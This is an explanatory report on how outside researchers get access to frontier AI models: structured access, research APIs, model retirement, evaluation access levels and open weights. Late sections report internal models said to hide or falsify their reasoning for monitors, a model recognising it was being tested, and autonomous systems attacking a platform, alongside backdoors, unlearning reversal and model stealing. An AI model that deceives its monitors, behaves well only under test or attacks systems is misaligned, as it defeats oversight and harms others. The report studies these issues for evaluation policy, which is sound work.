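# Outside researchers' access to frontier AI models

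## What closed release keeps from outside researchers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model, examine its internal workings and change it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights private and offer the model only through an app or an API, which lets programs send text to the developer's servers and receive replies. This is called closed release, and it is how most people use the strongest models.

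Developers have commercial reasons for closed release, since the weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. They also have safety reasons, since a company can watch for misuse of its API and cut off a customer but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Closed release also limits outside researchers, meaning anyone who studies a model without working for its developer, including academics, auditors and evaluation organisations. They can run only the experiments that the interface allows, on the versions that the developer still offers.

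### Five kinds of access

How much closed release matters to outside researchers depends on the experiment. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a white paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides access to language models into five kinds.

Sampling means sending prompts to a model, usually by the thousand, and collecting the replies. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one. Fuller sampling access includes these probabilities, reported as log-probabilities, and some control over how the software picks. Shlegeris and colleagues needed log-probabilities to compare how well people and language models guess the next token of a text.

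Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, which required writing a custom training objective.

Inspecting a model's internals includes examining its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Burns and colleagues searched activations for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which were which. Researchers also modify internals. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with public weights, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They copied activations from one input into the processing of another and checked whether the model still predicted the right name.

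The last kind is background information, such as the training data, the model's size and design, snapshots from different stages of training, and "families" of related models that differ in a known way. Ganguli and colleagues relied on a family to test whether models can avoid biased answers on request, comparing models of several sizes with different amounts of training on human feedback.

Anyone with enough hardware can get the first four kinds from open weights, but the fifth still depends on what the developer chooses to publish. Bucknall and Trager checked the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023 and found that none let customers inspect or modify the internals of the closed models.

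### Who studies which models

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety and classified each by how its authors had accessed the model, to see what kinds of access researchers use in practice. In the table, "Internal" means the authors or their organisation had built the model.

| Research area | Internal | Open-source | API only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
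| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 | 66 |

Alignment research here means work on making models behave as their users want. Almost three quarters of those papers involved fine-tuning, and none of them used an API. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, never relied on an API alone. Evaluation accounts for five of the six API-only papers, because most evaluations only observe behaviour. Company researchers worked on internal models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in one of their 18.

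The sample is small, and its share of papers with internal access is probably higher than in safety research as a whole because of where the search began. Bucknall and Trager started with 30 papers published since 2020 by five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and found the other 36 among papers citing those. They also collected all the papers in one week of April 2023, when few people had worked with GPT-4. More fundamentally, a count of published papers leaves out projects that people gave up.

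The evidence here comes from interviews with 12 researchers. Seven said that access was a major factor in which projects they took up. All seven were among the eight interviewees whose main affiliation was in academia. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this problem is in the field.

### Projects dropped or made expensive

One interviewee could not study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour because they had no practical way to fine-tune one. Downloadable models were no substitute, because the largest were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Another interviewee wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's replies to train it, but OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning.

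Seven of the twelve also brought up abilities that appear only in large models. One had hoped to learn how a model keeps track of variables, as when a user writes "let X denote sunflowers" and then talks about X. The big commercial models did this easily, but outside researchers could not inspect their internals. The best downloadable models struggled with the task, so there was little ability to study in them. Open-weight models now handle it well, but the same problem recurs whenever a new behaviour appears first in a closed model.

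Interviewees said that plenty of evaluation work needs only sampling, but sampling can be a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular reply once in every 10,000 samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 samples. Estimating the rate to within roughly 10% takes around 100 sightings, or a million samples. These figures are for one prompt. A PhD student told Bucknall and Trager that statistically significant results get expensive without free credits. OpenAI has a programme that offers researchers credits worth up to $1,000 each, but the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave the company no point for this programme because OpenAI does not disclose how it selects recipients.

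Log-probabilities can remove nearly all of this cost. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the logarithms simply add up. Take a reply of five tokens with log-probabilities of −0.50, −3.00, −2.20, −1.50 and −2.01. The sum is −9.21, and *e* to the power of −9.21 is one in 10,000. The researcher submits the prompt with the reply attached and reads off the answer after a single pass. (The API has to score text that the researcher supplies. One that lists only the few likeliest tokens at each step may leave out exactly the rare ones.)

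This gives the probability of one exact wording, but safety researchers usually care about how often a behaviour occurs, such as a model falsely telling a user that it has finished a task. The model can do that in an enormous number of ways, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum over all of them. If a 50-token reply had just two plausible choices at each position, there would be 2^50 versions, about a million billion, and somebody would have to decide which of them count as lies. A model could lie in one reply out of 100 even if each individual lie had a chance below one in a trillion. So for a broad class of behaviour, researchers go back to drawing samples and judging them. Reasoning models make even an exact wording hard to score, because they write out long working before they answer, and the probability of the answer depends on that working.

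### Results without an explanation

In November 2022, a pseudonymous writer, janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about an OpenAI model that kept giving nearly the same answer where one would expect variety. Janus assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback and based explanations of the behavior on that assumption. After publication, several credible sources told janus that OpenAI had not used that method. The observations still held, but, as Bucknall and Trager recount, the explanations no longer applied.

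Wei and colleagues excluded a comparison of two groups of OpenAI models from a 2023 experiment because they could not tell whether the models differed only in the property being studied. Eight of the twelve interviewees mentioned missing information of this kind. One gave the example of a model that seems averse to being shut down. An outsider cannot tell whether the training data contained text encouraging this, which the model may just be repeating, or contained nothing of the sort, which would mean the model has generalised in a worrying direction.

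Disclosure has probably got worse since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and reported an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about topics including training data and computing power. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure its models, so an outsider cannot rule out that a model scored well because it had memorised the answers. Part of the fall in the average may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and added companies in 2025. Still, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

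Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, no points on size and architecture or on the stages of training. OpenAI did state that it had trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which is more information than janus had. Open weights do not guarantee better information. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 points.

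### Results that nobody can repeat

Outside researchers also depend on the developer to keep the model unchanged. One interviewee complained that OpenAI would swap models in the middle of an analysis without telling anyone. Dated versions have largely solved this problem, though they are not available indefinitely. OpenAI now offers names that always point to the latest release, alongside dated versions that it promises not to change. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI credit for this system and for its change log.

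Results can quickly become uncheckable when a provider withdraws a model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a research team ranked eight model variants, and the provider withdrew four of them on 15 July 2026, a month after the measurements. One of the four had come second in the ranking and was the basis for another of the paper's comparisons. The team also wanted to know why some reasoning models had failed in earlier runs, but could not reproduce the failure because those models had been retired too. The second-placed model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, is open-weight, so a determined reviewer could download it and at least approximate the original set-up.

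Outside researchers can't download a closed model, so they lose access when the company retires it. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of model retirements, gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for GPT-4 and o1. The November version lists 11 December 2026 for o3 and GPT-5, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The dated version of GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months, which is short compared with the time academic work can take to be published. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. Versions that customers have fine-tuned are retired with the underlying model, so researchers studying fine-tuning lose those too.

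Much published research depends on these models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 clinical studies in which about 66% of the models evaluated were OpenAI's. Closed release does not account for every failed replication, however. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which tried to reproduce software engineering studies, found mostly the same defects as in other empirical work in that field. The only obstacle specific to language models was that some had been withdrawn, and this happened only with commercial models.

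Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retirement in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has committed to preserving weights and still offers Opus 3 through the API on request. It doesn't promise continued access to its other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. Preserved weights make later replication possible, but only if Anthropic agrees to run them.

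### What a research API would add

Bucknall and Trager's remedy was a research API, an interface that gives researchers more than the commercial one does. It is a form of structured access, in which people can use or study a model under controls that stop them from copying it. They asked for five features on top of extensive sampling. They left out access to the model's internals because they considered it too sensitive and the methods that use it too immature, at least in 2023.

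In August 2023, OpenAI's commercial API was the only one of the three checked that showed log-probabilities or offered fine-tuning as standard, so it is a reasonable test of how much access has changed since then.

| Feature | What researchers would get | OpenAI's commercial API, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | Which model is answering, its relative size, its training data and fine-tuning | Partly: dated names and a change log, but no size, architecture or training stages for o3 |
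| Log-probabilities and choice of sampling method | Figures for each token, and control over how software picks the next one | Partly: users report no log-probabilities while a model is reasoning |
| Version stability | Older models that stay available after new ones arrive | Partly: dated versions stay fixed until OpenAI shuts them down |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning at least, with details of the method | Closing: no new customers since May 2026, no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
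| Model families | Models that differ in one known respect | Partly: several sizes, without enough detail to rule out other differences |

The entry on log-probabilities rests mainly on OpenAI's user forum. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* a user quotes the API's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* another says the gap goes back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, has a working example on GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The official reference, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, confirms only that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The forum reports don't cover models released after the GPT-5 series. If they are right, the quick calculation above is unavailable when these models have reasoning switched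 on, which is when they are most capable.

Access to fine-tuning has shrunk. In 2023 OpenAI offered it only for its older GPT-3 models. It later extended the service to newer ones, and in May 2026 a user in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini as the remaining choices. A researcher starting now cannot use the self-serve platform. The interviewee whose research was entirely about how fine-tuning changes behaviour would now have to use an open-weight model or obtain a special arrangement.

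### Models that outsiders cannot use at all

A research API helps only with models that the developer lets outsiders reach. By mid-2026 some safety researchers were more worried about the others. The essay *Model access for third-parties*, posted that summer on a forum for the field, describes a "model access gap" between employees of the leading developers and everyone else. The author gives five causes, in decreasing order of expected severity:

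- developers never release their best models, or release them only to selected partners
- they release them months after their own staff start using them
- safeguards block outsiders' requests but not insiders'
- prices and rate limits keep outsiders from running models at the same scale
- outsiders cannot fine-tune or otherwise adapt a model to their own tasks.

The essay is mostly about using AI to speed up safety work. Its central argument is that a constant delay in access does more damage as AI progress accelerates. The author expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months. In one illustration from a forecasting model, the best internal system of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while the best from three months earlier speeds it up only about ninefold. These figures are speculative, and the author thinks they overstate the gap for outsiders, whose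 work gains less from AI than software research does.

A commenter pointed out that studying models is a separate need of comparable importance, and that it depends much more on fine-tuning and access to internals. The author had guessed that safeguards would be a minor nuisance, but one researcher replied that safeguards against cyberattacks had become "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy models. Another had been blocked while using a model to review ordinary strategy documents. These are anecdotes from a few weeks of use, but they come from the people the essay is meant to help.

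The evidence that companies are withholding models has since become stronger. Mills (2026) reported in November for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, but some of the models' results are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

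The case for holding such models back is serious, since the same sources describe them as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outside researchers would like to test that claim, but they cannot prompt these models unless the developer invites them in.

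## Giving researchers access without giving away the model

Bucknall and Trager took the idea behind their research API from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane argued that developers can let people work with a model that stays on the developer's computers, so they need not choose between publishing it and keeping it secret.

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

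Shevlane describes a trained model as both information and a tool. The information is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. When the model runs on a suitable computer, it is a tool that people can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

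Much of the earlier debate on responsible publication was about what information to withhold. Shevlane thought this could never work well for a technology with both good and bad uses, because a user who knows enough to run a model for good purposes also knows enough to run it for bad ones. His example is Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get the chatbot working only if they found substitute code online. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to look for the code may have been more responsible on average, but making users look for it is a very imprecise way to filter them.

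A developer also cannot take back information it has shared, which is a drawback because the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast and may change as other technologies appear. Recipients can also pass the information on to people the developer would never have chosen.

Shevlane wants developers to give access to their models under two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as a filter on replies, and others are procedures. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could strip medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Without them the use controls are easy to undo, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model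 to add an ability that the developer deliberately left out.

Both sets work best when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can also change the rules later or withdraw an ability that proves harmful. Engineers have also tried to protect models that run on users' own machines, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle".

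Shevlane suggests two options for researchers who need to see inside a model. They could send the developer a program to run, and the developer would return the results. Or the developer could give vetted researchers deeper access, on condition that they keep secret anything that would help someone rebuild the model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his shorter account of the same idea, adds that researchers could have special logins and study snapshots from earlier stages of training. He leaves open how much researchers could see before they knew enough to copy the model.

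### The objection about power

Under structured access, the developer decides who may study its model. Shevlane himself raises the objection that companies with commercial interests may decide badly and may not be held accountable.

He replies, first, that open release does not spread power in the way people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say in how others use it. If everyone can run the model privately, a community cannot enforce shared rules about it. The weak also don't necessarily gain the most from wide availability. An employee, for example, cannot simply put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane compares AI to handcuffs, which help the police because the police have legal authority to make arrests.

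He also replies that developers don't have to be the ones who decide. Governments could set the rules for access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, and could require developers to let outside researchers examine their models. Independent bodies could also set the standards.

The point about freedom and power seems right, but it does little for researchers. Someone testing whether a model deceives its users wants the freedom to run the test without asking permission from the company that a bad result would embarrass, not a say over other people's uses. The point about governments describes what could happen, and it answers the objection only where someone has taken the decision away from developers, which has hardly begun. OpenAI decided by itself to close its fine-tuning platform to new customers. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits companies that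 sign it to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that people still disagree about what this means. Structured access is compatible with public accountability, but in practice it still depends mostly on the developer's goodwill.

### How research access can spread capability

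Developers do have reasons to be careful. The cheapest way to copy a model's abilities is imitation, in which a rival fine-tunes a weaker model on a stronger one's replies. This requires only ordinary sampling. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to build its own models this way. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in. Any customer can attempt imitation, so turning researchers away would do little to prevent it. Research access adds to the risk mainly when it comes with higher usage limits or richer data, such as log-probabilities.

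Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and from it learned the models' width, a basic feature of their architecture. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and can't be run alone. Activations reveal much more. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to them can approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty". If they are right, withholding the weights from researchers who can see every activation does little to protect the model.

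Even a fact that doesn't help anyone copy a model can encourage imitators. Bucknall and Trager cite the model's size, which gives competitors a target to match.

Models given to researchers can also leak. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting the recipients did not prevent the leak. This is a strong point in favour of Shevlane's scheme, in which they would never have received a copy.

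### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to match each kind of access to the risks it creates. They work at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers. The table gives the part of their access–risk matrix that matters most for research. "Rebuilding" means learning enough about how a developer made a model to make a similar one. A dash means they gave no rating.

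| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies, including log-probabilities | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

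A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without this kind of access. It does not mean that the attack is likely, and the matrix does not estimate how often evaluators steal or leak anything. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative". Google supported the project, which is a possible conflict of interest because the paper is about how far companies should open up, although the paper does argue for more outside evaluation.

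They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. But read access to the weights seems more likely to spread capabilities, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Tampering mainly endangers other people who use the altered model. A researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers doesn't pose that danger, but could still train away the model's refusals and misuse the result. Fine-tuning may therefore be easier to offer safely than its place in the matrix suggests, and most of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample required it.

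### Safeguards and what they cost

Bucknall and Trager's first proposal is "differentiated access". Many researchers would get shallow access, and the developer would reserve sensitive access for those it has more reason to trust, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. Everyone would get only the minimum their project needs. Bucknall and Trager don't define fixed tiers, but Hurel and colleagues use three, based on Charnock and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026): black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some internals, such as log-probabilities, and fine-tuning) and white-box access (everything, including weights and training data). Fixed tiers are easier to write into a contract, but they bundle different kinds of access. A study that needs all of a model's activations but not its training data would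 still get both under white-box access.

Differentiated access limits how many people can leak the most sensitive material, but it does not stop any one of them from leaking it, as Meta found. It also reduces researchers' independence, because confidentiality may prevent them from publishing results that depend on what they saw. Somebody has to decide what counts as research and who is trustworthy, and well-known institutions will probably find it easier to qualify than a doctoral student with a good idea. The rule of minimum access is also hard to apply to exploratory work, because researchers often don't know in advance what they need to look at.

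Running researchers' code remotely protects the weights better, since they never leave the developer's servers. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, proposed having auditors write their code against a mock version of the system, then running it on the real one. This slows down trial-and-error work, and it may show the developer what the researcher is looking for. Somebody also has to check the results before they go out, because a program that returned every activation would undo that protection.

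It is not clear how much interpretability research could work this way. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought researchers could map which parts of a model matter for a task without seeing the numbers themselves. Another expected any such method to reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and size of the model's components. A third said interpretability work still needed full access to the code.

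A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's operator read what is inside. A developer could put its weights in one and a researcher could add their tests, so that neither has to show the other anything except the agreed results. Under remote execution, a developer that can read the test questions could train a model to pass them, and enclaves help prevent this. Charnock and colleagues name enclaves among the tools that could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement, such as that a reply came from a particular model, without revealing the data behind it. Both take extra engineering and computing power. Enclaves can also leak information, because attackers can sometimes infer what a processor is doing from its timing or power use. Hurel and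 colleagues list this kind of attack among the routes to model theft.

Developers can do without most of these precautions if researchers work in their offices, on machines from which they cannot copy anything. On-site researchers can explore freely and ask staff questions, and embedded evaluators are the fullest version of this arrangement. But few people can take part, the developer chooses them, and visitors can still remember what they saw. Simpler precautions, such as passwords that expire when a project ends and logs of what each researcher did, apply to every kind of access. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials and forgotten accounts as risks with nearly every kind.

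None of these measures stops a developer from turning down a project because it fears the findings. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board separate from the company's own research could review each application. They also suggest that a fully independent organisation could act as an intermediary between many developers and the researchers who apply to them. Shevlane similarly proposed a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who can use which capabilities. An independent organisation would do most to answer the objection about power, but it may be the hardest safeguard to set up. Bucknall and Trager warn that it could break competition law or give the leading companies even more power. Developers would also have to accept decisions they disagreed with, which they are unlikely to do unless the law requires it.

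### The case for open weights

Researchers don't need any of these arrangements when a model's weights are public. They can experiment freely on their own copy, and repeat the work years later, without applying to anyone or revealing to the developer what they are testing for.

Open releases still leave out details of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found that none came with the full recipe. The best models are also too big for most university laboratories to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up almost three terabytes, far more memory than a single AI chip has.

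Open models are now close enough to the frontier for most purposes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

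Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests, which would mean the shorter figures understate the gap. All of these comparisons leave out the models that companies keep for themselves.

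A delay of a few months is a problem mainly for research on behaviour that has only just appeared in closed models. It also limits the benefit of keeping weights private. If an open model with similar abilities arrives within half a year, the rest of the world gets some time to prepare, but no lasting protection.

The main argument against open weights is that nobody can undo a release, and this already has practical consequences. According to its creator, WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals in 2023, was an open model fine-tuned on malware data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals misuse closed models too. One used Anthropic's Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations, but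 Anthropic could see the activity on its own service.

Moonshot tried to publish its model's weights without the most dangerous skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Users may also be able to restore some of the lost skill by training the model further, as Shevlane warned.

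Moonshot also tested a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. On this test at least, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that they could not already download. That is a reasonable defence of a single release, because the danger of publishing weights depends heavily on what is already available. But every developer can use the same defence, and each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged.

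### The state as gatekeeper

Shevlane hoped that governments would set standards for access. The United States government has begun to decide who can use frontier models but has not yet published standards. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) calls this de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*.

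Anyone studying the two Anthropic models through the API would have had to stop for almost three weeks. Outside researchers who depend on a developer's permission now also depend on the government's, and its decisions are no more transparent to them. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their top models. Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October. Government involvement moves some decisions away from developers, as Shevlane wanted, but without the accountability that the move was meant to provide.

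The June withdrawal was possible because Anthropic held the only copies of the weights. The government has much less power over open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points, since developers lose control once the weights are public. The government could try to prevent publication, but recent Supreme Court rulings leave it only a narrow path, according to *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026). Courts may also have to decide whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question unsettled and argues for including free-speech protections in any licensing system, however it is resolved. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban on open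 weights and decided against it.

For now, the government can most easily restrict the models that outsiders already need permission to study. One question Conner lists as open is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters for outside evaluation because one of the most active evaluators is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

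## Setting the terms of an outside evaluation

Most outside evaluators, including the AI Security Institute, test a closed model early only if its developer invites them. An invited evaluator gets more access than a paying customer, but has to negotiate for it. The two sides must agree on which models and questions the evaluator will examine, how deeply it can look into the models, what the developer will disclose about them, how long the work can take, and how much of the result the evaluator may publish.

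### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, proposes a vocabulary for the first three choices. It defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. In the table, a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Gradients measure how a small change to each number inside the model would change its output.

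| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Replies and written reasoning, training snapshots, versions without refusal training, filters on or off | Adds log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on any data, the filters' responses | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | Adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Adds detailed contents of the datasets, full internal test reports, rules for staff access |
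| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row concerns the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code offers three standards for what is appropriate but doesn't list what each includes. In their own interpretation, Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each standard and treat AL1 as the minimum for signatories. They warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, isn't necessarily enough to comply.

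The mapping is also partly circular. Charnock and colleagues based best practice largely on what companies had publicly reported doing, so if every company gave evaluators less, the standard would fall too. They classed log-probabilities and fine-tuning as state of the art because OpenAI had offered both, and OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new customers. Still, they think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, since its security risks are small and companies already know how to manage them.

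### Whether deeper access changes the findings

The case for more than black-box access goes back to Casper and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing a model only through its replies is an unreliable way to find some faults. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. An evaluator who can only send prompts has to guess the trigger, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. Casper and colleagues also wanted evaluators to have documents such as training details and the developer's own test results.

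In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) tried eleven ways to restore dangerous knowledge that open-weight models had been trained to "unlearn". Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights. A model's resistance to the second group predicted its resistance to prompts that the team had set aside, and generally gave a cautious estimate of it. Evaluators who could alter the model therefore got a reasonable warning of what a cleverer prompt might later achieve. Fine-tuning undid even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small update to the weights.

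An evaluator who tries many prompts and finds no dangerous ability may still have missed one. How much this matters depends on who might misuse the model. If users of a closed model cannot fine-tune it, results from tampering with the model may overstate the danger those users pose today. The results matter more if the developer offers fine-tuning, if someone steals the weights, or if a user later finds a better prompt.

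The experiment doesn't settle how much depth of access matters for frontier models. Some of the prompt-search methods use the model's internals, so the experiment doesn't strictly compare black-box access with deeper access. The models were also open and much smaller than the best closed ones. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

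### One week or four

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judged by time alone, neither evaluation reached AL1.

In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests for the model, or find out why a test failed and run it again. Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the questions this leaves open. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, found low rates of deception but raised the concern that the model had recognised it was in a test. An honest model and one that behaves well only in tests would get the same score. Telling them apart takes new tests or access to the model's internals, and a week is little time for either.

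Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that customers get a different version from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter evaluation, since log-probabilities, for example, reduce the number of samples a test needs. But they don't consider access and time interchangeable, because deeper methods usually take longer to use.

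### The promise of employee-like access

Four weeks at the end of development would still be too late for some purposes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company's staff may use a model long before its release, and that some of the worst losses of control could happen then. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. Apollo's main example, which came to light in the summer of 2026, is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

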